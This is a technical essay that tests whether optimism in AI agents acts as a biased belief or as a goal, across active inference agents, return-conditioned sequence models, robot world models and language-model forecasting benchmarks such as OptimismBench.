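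One experiment simulated 200 childhoods, each with one event a week for five years. The agents started at an optimism level of 0.8 and had no preferences and no actions to choose between. Bad events generally lowered their optimism, though agents with similar histories could end up at different levels. One agent whose events were 98% bad finished at 0.07, while another whose events were 56% good finished at 0.86. Fisher and colleagues attribute some of the variation to timing, because an event has more effect when the agent has seen few others.

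Another experiment gave agents a version of the human belief-updating task, in 70 runs of 70 trials. Optimists learned more from good news, and the imbalance was largest at an optimism level of 0.9. Agents at that level resembled 14 healthy people in an earlier study, and agents at 0.5 resembled 15 people with depression. The researchers tried a range of settings for how strongly optimism affects learning and looked for those that best replicated earlier findings, so the resemblance is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

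The remaining experiment was a gambling task of 60 trials. One arm won or lost $4, the other won or lost $1, and agents could also decline to play. All the agents had the same fixed preferences. The agent with an optimism level of 0.1 tried both arms, gave up after a few losses and lost money overall. The agent at 0.5 kept switching arms after losses. The agent at 0.7 soon settled on the $4 arm and did best, while the most optimistic agent did less well. With only 60 trials per agent, luck may account for some of the difference between neighbouring levels.

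The controllability test correctly classifies the optimism as a belief. Suppose two agents both expect a win with probability 0.9 in the optimistic state and 0.3 in the pessimistic one. When an experimenter makes each agent pull a particular arm, the one with an optimism level of 0.9 forecasts a win with probability 0.84, and the one at 0.1 forecasts 0.36. Their preferences are identical, so the difference must come from the belief. The simulated childhoods are a purer case, because those agents had no influence over events and still began with a bias towards good ones.

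The update-resistance test classifies the agent's optimism differently across experiments. In the childhood simulation, bad events eroded the optimism, so it counts as a belief. In the belief-updating task, Fisher and colleagues gave the agent such a confident prior about its own optimism that it could not learn. The optimism would survive any amount of bad news and so count as a goal, although it affects forecasts in much the same way as in the childhood simulation.

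Checking that the agent had taken in the evidence would not prevent this mistake, because the agent did revise its belief about each event, such as whether it would get cancer. Only its belief about how optimistic to be stayed fixed. In the gambling task, the optimism affected what the agents did, so an investigator looking for signs that it drove behaviour would have found some.

### Preferences learned by counting

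Sajid, Ball and colleagues also let agents on the frozen lake learn their own preferences. These agents started with none and added to C each time they encountered an outcome. Some fell into the hole first and couldn't leave, so they kept observing themselves there and came to prefer it. Others kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agents learned about the lake and their own preferences together, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

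In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to agents with neural networks. They trained each agent's model of its environment, then froze it and let only the preferences change. In a small room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there. On a lake whose layout never changed, repeated experience made the agents more confident of their preferences. When the layout changed every 20 steps, they remained uncertain and kept exploring.

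These learned preferences pass the controllability test. Because the model was frozen, an agent's forecast of what it would see after a given series of moves could not change, so new preferences could affect only which moves it chose. The hole-seeking agents that learned about the lake while forming their preferences are harder to assess. Their beliefs and preferences came from the same experience, so recording both would show them rising together. An experimenter would have to edit C directly to show that the forecast for each route doesn't depend on it.

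A learned preference, however, looks like a belief on the update-resistance test. Suppose C starts with one count each for the Frisbee, the hole and plain ice, and the agent ends nine episodes in the hole. Its preference for the hole is then 10/12, or 0.83. If the experimenter closes the hole and arranges for the next 30 episodes to end at the Frisbee, the preference for the hole falls to 10/42, or 0.24, and the preference for the Frisbee rises to 31/42, or 0.74. A belief with the same starting counts would change by the same amounts. If the experimenter had left the agent alone, it would have kept visiting the hole, and its preference would have seemed as stable as a fixed one.

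Junker and colleagues illustrate their doubts about this kind of learning with an agent in an Italian village that has a single restaurant. The agent orders at random and counts how often it chooses each dish. Spaghetti comes out slightly ahead, so the agent concludes that spaghetti is its favourite and eats it for the rest of its life. Counting meals doesn't explain how a person can tell from one bite whether she likes a dish, or why she may grow tired of it later.

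This is a good objection to the theory that people acquire preferences by counting, but it doesn't show that a preference acquired that way is a belief. The agent by the wall had a model that could predict what it would see if it walked away, and it used its preference to decide not to. The preference therefore acted as a goal, even though evidence could change it as easily as it could change a belief.

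### Where the tests disagree

When the two tests agree about one of these agents, they are right, although a handful of hand-picked designs can't establish an error rate. When they disagree, neither test is consistently more reliable. For example, the preference in the generalised free energy agent is a goal and the fixed optimism in the belief-updating task is a belief, but both produce the same pair of results.

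In a simulation, an investigator could separate the preference from optimism by holding the agent's predictions for each policy fixed and changing each variable in turn. Changing the preference would still change which policy the generalised agent chose, because the risk term compares the predictions with C. Changing the level of optimism would not, because optimism affects choices only through the agent's predictions.

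| Variable | What it is | Controllability test | Update-resistance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, separate from forecasts | Goal | Goal (right) | Goal (right) |
| Preference in generalised free energy | Goal that also distorts forecasts | Biased belief (wrong) | Goal (right, if some of the evidence is favourable or the investigator can read C) |
| Optimism that the agent can unlearn | Biased belief | Biased belief (right) | Biased belief (right) |
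| Optimism that the researchers hold fixed | Biased belief | Biased belief (right) | Goal (wrong) |
| Preference learned by counting | Goal | Goal (right) | Biased belief (wrong) |

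## What happens in sequence models told to expect a high return?

Some machine-learning methods control an agent with a sequence model, a network that learns to continue records of past states, actions and rewards, as a language model continues text. To set a goal, the user enters the desired result as if it were already known, and the model fills in the actions that went with that result in the records. The stated result guides the agent's choices, as a goal does, but it can also change what the model predicts about things the agent can't control.

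### Asking for a return and searching for one

The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of an episode. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each recorded episode as a sequence of returns, states and actions, R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, where Rₜ is the return the agent collected from step t onward. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it, including that return. When the agent is acting, nobody knows the return yet, so the user enters the one they want, which is called return conditioning. After each step, the program reduces this target by the reward just received.

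In one example, the records were random walks on a graph, with a penalty for every step before the goal. The model found the shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target, although the records included no expert demonstrations. On simulated walking tasks, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for a leading conventional method.

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained a model called Trajectory Transformer to predict states and rewards as well as actions. It plans by beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps the best few at each step. Language programs use beam search to find probable sentences, but Janner and colleagues kept the candidates with the highest sum of reward so far and predicted future reward. The agent takes the first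 action of the best sequence and then searches again.

A user can also direct Trajectory Transformer toward a goal state by putting the desired final state at the front of the sequence, so that every later prediction depends on it. If that final state included a dry afternoon, the model would probably predict a clear morning.

### A gamble between +10 and −10

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a choice between two actions to show what can go wrong. Action a1 leads to a reward of +10 or −10, and a2 leads to 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. On average, a1 earns 0 and a2 earns 5. The training data come from an agent that chose at random.

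Every episode with a return of 10 began with a1. If the user follows the usual advice and sets the target to the highest return in the data, Decision Transformer picks a1 and gets an average return of 0. The episodes with a return of 10 also all ended in the good state, so the probability of the good state given a1 and a return of 10 is 1, although its true probability after a1 is 0.5. This false forecast is implicit in the standard Decision Transformer, which outputs only actions, but a version that also predicted states would output it.

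Other targets distort the forecast in other ways. With a target of 6, the model picks a2 and forecasts the better of a2's two outcomes with certainty. With a target of −10, it picks a1 and forecasts the bad outcome with certainty. A target of 5, the true average for a2, matches no episode in the data.

Trajectory Transformer also picks a1, but it may correctly give each outcome of a1 a probability of 0.5. The search then compares the four possible sequences and keeps the one that ends with 10. An investigator would therefore find optimism in the winning plan but not in the model's predictions of what follows a1.

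In Decision Transformer, the two tests give different results for the target return. If the action is fixed at a1, changing the target from −10 to 10 raises the model's implied probability of the good outcome from 0 to 1. Under the controllability test, the target is therefore a biased belief, even though it also selects the action.

Suppose the good outcome becomes much rarer, following a1 only one time in a hundred, and the researchers retrain the model on new data. With a target of 10, the model still gives the good outcome a probability of 1 after a1, because conditioning on success discards every episode in which a1 failed. Failure doesn't lower the target either. The target stays at 10 after a reward of 0, and subtracting a reward of −10 would raise it to 20. The update-resistance test therefore counts the target as a goal. The preference in generalised free energy produced the same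 two results.

### Weighting outcomes by their reward

Control as inference, which assumes success and works backwards to the actions, gives a softer version of the same effect. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a form in which the probability of success at each step is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the reward at that step and T is a temperature. Assuming success at every step therefore multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible course of events by exp(R/T), where R is the total reward.

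The two outcomes of a1 differ by 20 in reward, so the weighting multiplies the odds of the good one by e^(20/T). At T = 10 the multiplier is 7.4, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. At T = 5 it is 55, which raises the probability to 0.98. The biased agent with the lamp multiplied the odds of every good outcome by 4, but here the multiplier depends on the difference in reward. The outcomes of a2 differ by only 2, so at T = 10 its multiplier is just 1.2.

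The inference scores each action as T ln E[exp(r/T)], where E is the average over the true probabilities.

| | Probability of the better outcome after a1 | Probability of the better outcome after a2 | Score of a1 | Score of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 4.34 | 5.05 |
| T = 5 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.63 | 5.10 |
| Transition probabilities held fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 5 |

At T = 10, the agent still prefers a2 despite the distortion. The ranking reverses when T falls to about 8, so at T = 5 the agent prefers the gamble, a1. As T approaches zero, the distorted probability of a1's good outcome approaches 1, as it does in Decision Transformer with a target of 10.

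Levine explains the distortion as an assumption that the agent can influence chance events, subject to a penalty. Under the probabilities inferred at T = 10, a1 earns 7.62 on average. Subtracting a penalty of 3.28 for their departure from the true probabilities leaves a score of 4.34. At a lower temperature, the penalty for the same departure is smaller.

The assumption extends to events that no action affects. Suppose the agent also gets a reward of 10 if tomorrow is dry, and the true probability of dry weather is 0.60. At T = 10, the inferred probability of dry weather is 0.80, whatever the agent does.

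Levine removes the distortion by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting the inference change only the policy. Each action's score is then its ordinary expected reward, as in the last row of the table. Temperature still affects how often the agent picks the better action, a2 (62% of the time at T = 10 and 73% at T = 5), but the agent gives a1's good outcome a probability of 0.5 at both temperatures. Reward now influences forecasts only through the agent's choice of action, so reward counts as a goal under the controllability test.

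*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the uncorrected optimism as an artefact of exact inference, "not a feature". The correction makes no difference in a deterministic world, because each action has only one possible result and no weighting can change it. This helps to explain why Decision Transformer did well on its original tests, most of which involved little chance.

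Some researchers use the optimism deliberately. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) describes a learning rule, derived from control as inference, that replaces each prediction error δ with (e^(βδ) − 1)/β. With β = 1, a result better than expected by 1 counts as 1.72, and one worse by 1 counts as −0.63. A learner using this rule tends to stay optimistic, like the one with unequal learning rates for good and bad news. Kobayashi's algorithm trains a group of optimistic and pessimistic learners and bases its policy on the median of their errors.

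### Separate models of the driver and the road

For their SPLT Transformer, Villaflor and colleagues trained separate models: a policy model that predicts the agent's actions and a world model that predicts the states and rewards that follow. Each model also takes a short code of up to four binary variables. In a driving task, the policy code might determine how closely to follow the car ahead, and the world code whether that car brakes. Four variables give each model 16 codes, so the planner can simulate all 256 combinations. It then picks the policy code with the best worst-case result. In the gamble, the worst result is −10 for a1 and 4 for a2, so it picks a2.

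The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car following another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car braked hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it sped away. The following car could not know which would happen. It earned reward for distance travelled and lost 100 if it crashed.

| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
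| Decision Transformer, target set to the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the average return of the best driver in the data | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |

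When given the highest target return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. SPLT Transformer almost matched the best driver in the data, which averaged 78.6.

The results were less clear in a more realistic simulator. In a town absent from the training data, SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of its routes. Decision Transformer completed 92.0% with the highest target and 96.0% with a hand-tuned target, while Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0%. A conventional method with cautious value estimates completed 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, SPLT Transformer scored 68.5 and the hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4. Each method had only three training runs, and the standard deviation for Decision Transformer with the highest target was 7.1 percentage points in the unseen town. The simple task is therefore much better evidence that the optimism caused the crashes.

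Planning for the worst case avoids reckless choices but can underestimate the average return. The planner values a2 at 4, although a2 earns 5 on average. It would also choose a certain 4 over a gamble with a 99% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 3. An investigator who read only the value of the chosen plan might mistake this caution for a pessimistic belief.

### The controllability test as a training objective

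The policy codes in SPLT Transformer may still contain information about luck, because the network that assigns them during training sees what happened after each action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, raise this objection and propose a method that removes such information. Their model also summarises each recorded episode in a variable z and learns to predict actions from z, but z must satisfy two constraints:

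MI(rₜ ; z | hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and hₜ is the history before step t. Given the history, the current state and the action, z must therefore add no information about the next reward or the next state. This training objective applies the same condition to z that the controllability test places on a goal.

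In the gamble, the return breaks the second constraint because, after a1, a return of 10 reveals which state followed, which is one bit of information. A variable that recorded only the action would satisfy both constraints. Episodes labelled a1 would then average a return of 0, and episodes labelled a2 would average 5.

The method also learns V(z), the average return of the episodes with each value of z. To act, it samples many values of z, picks the one with the highest V and gives it to the policy. In the gamble, it would pick the value of z for a2.

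Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is consistent: V(z) equals the average return the agent earns when it acts on z. Because z carries no information about luck, the recorded episodes with a given z contain good and bad luck in the same proportions as the real environment. An agent that chooses actions as in those episodes therefore produces the same range of episodes, with the same average return. The proof assumes that learning is perfect and that rewards and transitions have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment. In practice, another network estimates how much z reveals about luck, and training penalises that amount, so the constraints hold only approximately.

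The clearest experiment used two slot machines. Suppose the better machine pays out 90% of the time but accounts for only 100 of 1,000 recorded plays, while the worse one pays out 10% of the time and accounts for the other 900. Each then produces about 90 wins. A model that chooses machines according to their share of the recorded wins therefore plays each half the time and wins 50% of its games. When the researchers varied the odds, Dichotomy of Control always came close to the best possible result, which is 90% in this example.

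Another experiment used a frozen lake where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The data were 100 episodes from a trained agent that took random actions 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. At 30%, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, Decision Transformer had little advantage over simple imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also generally beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

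### An agent's own actions as evidence

The consistency guarantee fails if the people or programs that produced the data knew something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices without this information learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

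If the model now picks a box itself, it predicts with certainty that it will get the prize, although the correct probability is 0.5. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which was correct only for the expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion and correct it by treating the model's action as an intervention, written do(a). An intervention leaves the model's beliefs about the past unchanged, so P(prize | do(a)) = 0.5.

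An investigator who applies the controllability test to a sequence model could make its forecasts too optimistic by typing an action into the sequence. The model may treat the action as an informed expert's choice and predict success, even though the investigator chose it by coin toss. This can happen without a target return, so the optimism doesn't depend on return conditioning. Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a target return is itself an action, and that conditioning on it can give a model equally false information about its situation.

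They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

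Losing didn't correct the mistake because the model treated its own choice of machine as stronger evidence for that machine than the loss was against it. If the expert plays a machine, that machine is six times as likely to be the best as any given alternative, other things being equal. A loss divides those odds by three, so a model that mistakes its own play for the expert's doubles the odds in favour of a machine each time it plays it and loses. Because this false belief grows stronger despite contrary evidence, the update-resistance test would count it as a goal.

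Ortega and colleagues suggest training the model while it acts. The model makes its own choice, and the expert then says what they would have done. The expert must therefore be available during training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem. The delusion matters less when the model's observations already reveal what the expert knew.

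### Planners and world models since 2025

Over-optimism is now a recognised weakness of return conditioning. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several remedies, including Dichotomy of Control and a method that groups similar episodes and conditions on each group's returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels the recorded episodes to make the model more reliable in games that involve chance.

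The problem has also appeared in diffusion planners, which generate a whole plan at once by removing noise from random numbers. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports overly optimistic plans from a planner that searches for hidden targets and generates states and actions together. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) uses a separate network to predict the range of returns a plan might produce, and a setting that makes plans cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. But this network steers the predicted future states directly, so changing the setting could still alter forecasts of things the agent doesn't control.

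Much of the newer evidence comes from robot world models, which take a starting image and a series of actions and generate a video of what happens next. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define optimism bias as the tendency of such a model to show success when the actions should fail. They keep the scene the same and change the actions, for example by making the robot release an object too early. This closely resembles the part of the controllability test that fixes the action, and these models aren't given a target return that could explain a skew toward success. The researchers found the bias across the 12 model configurations they evaluated, and larger models didn't reliably follow actions better.

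They attribute this to robot datasets consisting mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on them can learn that such scenes usually end well and give too little weight to the robot's actions. The people who recorded the demonstrations wanted the robot to succeed, and the model learned a biased belief from their successes without having that goal itself. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) likewise describes existing datasets as heavily biased towards success.

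If the skew is a biased belief, suitable data should correct it. *VLAW* (2026) found that a world model trained only on expert demonstrations was too optimistic, and that adding a mixture of successes and failures largely removed the bias. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, running the altered versions to see which failed, and training existing models on the results.

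On one set of simulated tasks, a model with extra training on the usual data predicted success for 80% of 484 confirmed failures. In four training runs with the altered demonstrations, the figure fell to between 30% and 43%. On a physical robot arm moving a cup, false predictions of success fell from 27 of 30 failures to 10 of 30 for one of the retrained models. The training changed the robot's performance much less than the model's forecasts. In simulation, the robot's success rate across all the tasks was 96.8% with the usual data and 96.6% with the altered demonstrations.

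A model can become less optimistic without forecasting better. On another set of tasks, the retrained model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. Its optimism was low because it predicted failure almost every time, and it could barely tell successes from failures.

The kind of failure in the training data also matters. Xu and colleagues compared altered demonstrations with fresh failures from the robot's normal operation, using the same number of failures for each task. The model's predicted value was 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones after training on the altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher after training on the fresh failures. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a success, so the model has to learn what the change in action did. An investigator using the update-resistance test on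 a world model should therefore supply altered demonstrations and check that the model still predicts success when the actions work.

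## Do language models' forecasts lean toward good outcomes, and which test do they pass?

Language models will give a probability for almost any event, so an investigator can ask for their forecasts directly instead of inferring them from their choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated probabilities with what they do in differently worded tasks. It finds that capable models' stated probabilities are good measurements of their beliefs, although their actions don't always fit those probabilities.

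### Paired questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, look for optimism by asking about the same event twice. Each of their 60 main scenarios describes an uncertain situation, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes the exam and, in a separate query, the probability that the student doesn't. The score, in percentage points, is

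Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

averaged over the scenarios. A consistent model scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism.

By this measure, 14 of the 16 models tested were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two were pessimistic, with Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. The choice of model affected scores far more than the scenario's topic did, and more than the language of the question did.

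Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, trained only to continue text, with the chat versions that companies made by training them further. The further training lowered Skew by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, but raised it by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family. Skew also rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model. It fell by 2.8 points in a Mistral model, but the base version of that model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but they haven't tested this.

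### What Skew measures

Skew simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which treats success and failure identically. A model that gives the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing scores −8, and so does a model that gives the reverse. A thoroughly optimistic model that gave a 95% chance of passing and a 5% chance of not passing would score zero.

A positive Skew therefore means that a model's two answers add up to more than 100. This would happen if the model tended to overestimate the probability of whatever event the question named, good or bad. The chat version of Gemma, with a Skew of +36, gave answers that added up to 136 on average. That looks more like a habit of agreeing with the question than like optimism. The formula can't separate the two, although Cho and Koshiyama say that their design does.

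They do report the two answers separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages each model's P(success) with 100 − P(failure), which cancels out any tendency to overrate the probability of whichever event the question asks about.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success, averaged over both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
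| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

On this average, the models are within about five points of each other, and Sonnet, classed as a pessimist, gives success a slightly higher chance than Gemini Pro, classed as an optimist. Haiku's positive Skew comes entirely from its high estimates of failure. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities and call this joint inflation "rather than directional optimism", but they still count it among the 14 optimists.

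The scenarios are fictional, so nobody can check how often such students pass, or therefore whether 51% is too high or 46% too low. *OptimismBench* is good evidence that models give inconsistent probabilities and that further training affects how they are inconsistent, but not that their forecasts lean toward good outcomes.

### Both tests on other people's outcomes

The controllability test would classify the inconsistency as a fault in the models' beliefs, because a model can't influence whether a fictional student passes. Cho and Koshiyama also reworded scenarios to be about "you" or a close friend instead of a stranger, and the results changed by less than 2 points in the two models they tested. This check is only loosely related to control, since the model had nothing to decide in any version.

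*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test in which a model estimates how likely a good or bad situation is, first for an abstract person and then for itself. Unlike Skew, this comparison distinguishes good situations from bad ones. But it shares a weakness with Weinstein's student surveys, since a model that rates its own chances as better than average may be right.

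The results of the update-resistance test are ambiguous. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated it and Skew fell to zero. This suggests a biased belief, but the models could have copied the number from the question without revising anything. A more informative test would show the model a long record of past applicants and then ask about a new one without stating a rate.

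Some problems require a model to combine a stated rate with further evidence. For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of being ill. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) included such problems in experiments on models from late 2026 and concluded that near-perfect arithmetic doesn't make a model immune to bias from context. Zero Skew on a stated rate is therefore weak evidence about how the same model judges cases where it has to work out the rate itself.

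Warning a model about optimism had less effect than stating the rate. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a drop they describe as about a third of its Skew. The warning contained no information about the student or the exam, so a model with a sincere but mistaken belief would have had little reason to change it. The remaining Skew therefore doesn't show that the model has a goal that resists evidence.

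Adding a sentence of real evidence moved forecasts much further. In GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, favourable sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The two kinds of sentence may have differed in strength, so the gap doesn't establish that good news influences the models more.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found the opposite imbalance after giving models matched evidence that a patient was getting better or worse. With strong evidence, the models' risk estimates moved 19.7 points further for worsening than for improvement. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much room each estimate had to move. In both studies, evidence that raised the probability of an event had more effect than evidence that lowered it, whether the event was good or bad. Asking models for the chance of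 recovery instead of the risk would help show whether the clinical result came from the bad news or from the wording of the question.

Another set of questions in *OptimismBench* strengthens the evidence in four steps, so the probability should keep moving in the same direction. It moved the wrong way 28% to 33% of the time in English and up to 47% of the time in other languages. A model that updates this erratically may keep a skewed forecast after contrary evidence because it handles sequences of evidence badly, in which case the update-resistance test would misclassify a reasoning error as a goal.

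### Claude 1.3 at the slot machines

Some evidence of optimism comes from models that learn from results listed in their prompts. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) tested Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 1.3 on gambling tasks psychologists had designed for people. Each prompt listed the outcomes of earlier plays, and Claude chose which of two slot machines to play next. In the basic task, Claude visited four casinos 24 times each. Each machine paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time.

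The researchers ran the task 50 times and fitted a model with separate learning rates, which were 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. People doing the same task had shown a similar but weaker asymmetry. With Claude's rates, one win would raise an estimated chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.94, and six losses in a row would bring it back to 0.50. On a machine that paid half the time, the formula for unequal learning gives an average estimate of about 0.90.

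In another task, the prompt also reported what the machine Claude hadn't chosen would have paid. Claude still learned more from good surprises on the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad surprises on the other one. Both tendencies favour the choice already made. A model with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it, explained the behaviour better than a model with four separate rates.

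Finally, the researchers mixed Claude's own plays with plays that the prompt attributed to someone else. For Claude's own plays, the fitted rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate was enough for both good and bad surprises, so the asymmetry disappeared.

Chambon and colleagues found the same patterns in people in 2020. Their participants learned more from good surprises on options they chose and from bad surprises on options they rejected. When the experiment made the choice for them, they learned equally from both. The Claude version changed slightly more than who made the choice, because another person both chose the machine and received the money. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* also reports that people learn faster from choices they make freely than from ones they are told to make.

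This kind of bias could lead an investigator who uses the controllability test to mistake a false belief for a goal. Suppose a machine pays half the time. By the same formula, an agent with rates of 0.35 and 0.08 would come to expect the machine to pay about 81% of the time if it had chosen the machine itself, and 50% if it had only watched someone else play. The 81% is wrong, because the agent's choice doesn't affect how often the machine pays. But the skew looks like a goal because it is confined to outcomes that depend on the agent's own choices, and it disappears if the experimenter makes those choices during learning.

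The experimenter can easily avoid the mistake by letting the agent learn freely and fixing the action only when asking for a forecast. An agent that has learned to expect 81% should still expect it when the experimenter chooses the machine for the next play. That exposes the error, as it did for the gambler who trusted his own throws.

### Whether the asymmetry is real or rational

Schubert and colleagues argue that lopsided learning may be the right strategy for these tasks. They trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on thousands of such gambling problems, a method that tends to produce nearly optimal learners. The networks outperformed Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates showed all three patterns. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024), simulated agents also benefited from learning more from good surprises than from bad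 ones, perhaps because this made them less likely to abandon a good option after an unlucky result.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, argues that the apparent bias may come from the model used to measure it. An unbiased Bayesian learner changes its estimates less as evidence accumulates, so it switches between options less often than a learner with a constant learning rate. When Godara fitted the usual model, which has two constant learning rates, to such a learner, the fit showed both a bias toward good surprises and a bias toward past choices, although the learner had neither.

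This objection weakens the argument from the trained networks. If the networks are close to ideal Bayesian learners, their apparent asymmetry may be an artefact of the fitting method, and so may some of Claude's. Claude's rates differ so much that I wouldn't yet call the whole effect an artefact, but choices alone don't show whether it is one.

 Asking the model directly for its estimate of each machine would be a better check.

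Newer models also rarely switch after a loss. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek through 200 games of 100 plays for each setting. When both machines paid out 25% of the time, the models at their most predictable setting switched after only 3% to 9% of losses, and in at least 90% of games they played one machine at least 80% of the time. People in an earlier study with the same odds had split their plays about evenly.

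Wang and colleagues explain this with a single low learning rate and a strong tendency to pick whichever machine currently looks better. They didn't fit separate rates for good and bad surprises, so their study isn't evidence for or against the asymmetry in Claude 1.3. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, fits both rates and defines optimism as the difference between them. Godara's objection applies to that measure too.

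### Forecasts of their own success

As with the lamp, a high forecast may be accurate self-prediction, so researchers compare each model's forecasts with its own record.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates still predicted, better than chance, which tasks they would solve.

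Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the same combination on much harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its forecasts for the 87 that remained after checks averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Still, the solved problem had the higher forecast in about 71% of random pairings of a solved problem with an unsolved one. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

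Letting the model choose the problems may have widened the gap. If its forecasts are partly noise, the problems with high forecasts will include many that it happened to overrate. This selection effect can't explain the results of *Blind Spots* (2026), in which models forecast their success on fixed sets of computer tasks. All the models were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points in the cases reported in detail. On the harder set, their forecasts fell by less than their success rates did.

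These forecasts still depend on what the model will do, so it might overestimate its success by wrongly predicting its own actions, like the lamp agent that uses its switch less reliably than it expects. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software repairs and asked copies of the same models for forecasts before, during and after the work. The forecasts made afterwards provide a way to check this explanation, because once a repair is finished, the actions are fixed and only their result is uncertain.

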